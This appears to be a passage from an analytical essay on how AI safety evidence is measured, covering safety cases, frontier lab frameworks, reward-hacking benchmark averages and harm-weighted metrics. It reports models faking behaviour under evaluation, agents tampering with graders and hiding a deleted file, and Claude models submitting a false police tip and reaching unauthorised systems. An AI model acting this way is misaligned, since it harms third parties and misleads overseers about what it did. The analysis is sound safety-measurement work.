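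It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That may no longer be a safe assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### What official frameworks require

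The safety case follows a five-step process from the UK AI Security Institute, where three of the six authors work. As Clymer and colleagues apply it, a developer first specifies the harm and the attacker that the safeguards have to stop, then describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. The developer has to choose a measure that suits the threat rather than start from a target refusal rate. The Institute warns that safeguards can become less effective after release as more people try to break them, so even a good measurement needs repeating.

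Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets standards that are mostly about effort. The version that took effect in July, which Anthropic listed as current in December 2026, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Developers of such models should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require showing that the safeguards are hard to get around reliably and for long.

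The threshold doesn't specify a refusal rate. It might allow an occasional harmful answer, but not a method that elicits harmful answers day after day. For models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind, the standard is closer to a worst case, because the safeguards should hold even against well-funded and well-staffed attackers. These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for the lower threshold but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

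The policy also calls for a strong argument that AI systems themselves won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. One such act would be too many, so a low rate per task isn't enough. The *Risk Report* returns to expected values here, claiming that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". Inventing precise numbers would be less honest, but without numbers readers can't easily multiply the probabilities by the harms and check whether the result is acceptable.

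According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to build an internal method for breaking its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. It announced in October 2026 that it had reached this goal. This is evidence about the worst case that skilled people and machines have found so far, but there may be worse ones.

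OpenAI's framework likewise has thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in 2025 that several evaluations showed its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends on what it could help someone do. If it does cross, the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate, and a refusal rate can be part of that evidence. OpenAI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra withstands several attempts by an adapting attacker comes closer to measuring how much effort an attacker needs.

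### What an average over 25 scenarios can decide

Gray Swan's tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for instance by tampering with the program that grades its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

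The published score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Such an average does limit how often a model can have cheated in each scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8% across the 25 scenarios, so its rates add up to 20%, and it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of the runs of any one scenario. Claude Fable 5.2's rates add up to 102.5%, so it may have cheated in every run of one scenario and almost never in the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average is high enough that it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

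A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised on many kinds of task therefore has good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average is much less useful for choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. If the agent will only manage storage, the company needs the result for that scenario, and a few runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If the model doesn't cheat in any of five runs, its true rate could still be as high as 45%.

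It is also unclear how far the results carry over to more dangerous work. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An August 2026 Anthropic study mentioned by InternetUA gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating score is therefore a reason for concern, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety because the model may never have encountered the situation in which it would do something much worse.

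### Incidents that matter whatever their rate

One event can be enough to change a decision. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when, on 18 July, it used the form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

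Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

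The event showed that the instructions had a gap, which could have affected every run that used them. Multiplying the harm of one ignored message by its tiny rate leaves this out and makes the response look excessive. It took about two months to detect and report the tip, so Anthropic couldn't assume it knew of every case. A single counterexample refutes a claim such as "our tests don't affect outsiders", however many runs go well. The suspension does have a drawback, because realistic tests are valuable and stopping them may hide more serious problems. That is a good reason to end it once the monitoring works.

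The rate of a rare incident also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which gives one incident per 120 million transcripts. In an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed a model might have had internet access, Anthropic found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts.

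The rate was higher still in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual security safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. For someone planning a similar test, this figure is a better guide than the rate per 120 million transcripts, which is diluted by runs in which the model had no opportunity to do this kind of harm.

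### Weighting items by their consequences

An ordinary average counts a trivial failure and a disastrous one equally. If failures differ in harm, the expected harm per case is

average failure rate × average harm + covariance of failure rate and harm

The covariance between failure and harm is positive when a model fails more often on the items where failure causes more harm. Suppose a test has 90 minor items, on which a failure causes 1 unit of harm, and 10 serious items, on which a failure causes 100. One model fails on five minor items and another on one serious item. The second model has the lower failure rate, 1% instead of 5%, but causes 20 times as much harm. A test designer can correct for this by multiplying each failure by its harm before averaging.

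The results then depend on the weights. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. Of these, 40.7% are graded as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. If the four grades are weighted 0, 1, 10 and 100, the 121 severe reports account for 62% of the total harm. If severe reports are weighted 1,000 instead, they account for 94%. A designer should therefore publish the weights and show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking of the models.

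Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, derive weights for a different purpose. They treat a benchmark as an incentive, since developers work on whatever raises their scores. In the simplest case, with one item, the best weight is

weight = x × w / (x + r × s)

Here w is the value to society of better performance on the item, x is how easily developers can improve it, s is how noisy the results are, and r is how much developers dislike risk. If w is 100 and r × s is nine times x, the item's weight is only 10. Lowering the weight makes sense when the goal is to steer developers' effort, because they may not invest in something that hardly affects their scores.

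The same reduction would be a mistake when estimating harm. Rare, catastrophic failures produce noisy results and may be hard to fix, so the formula could give them little weight when a regulator needs to count their full harm. Haupt and colleagues don't propose the formula for that use. They measure value by which tasks workers want AI to take over or help with, and they say this measure leaves out effects on safety.

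Weights also can't reveal a failure that the test missed. Suppose an item has a weight of one million and a model passes it 300 times out of 300. The measured weighted harm is zero, because there are no failures to multiply. But by the rule of three, the model could fail on up to 1% of attempts, for an expected harm of up to 10,000 units per attempt.
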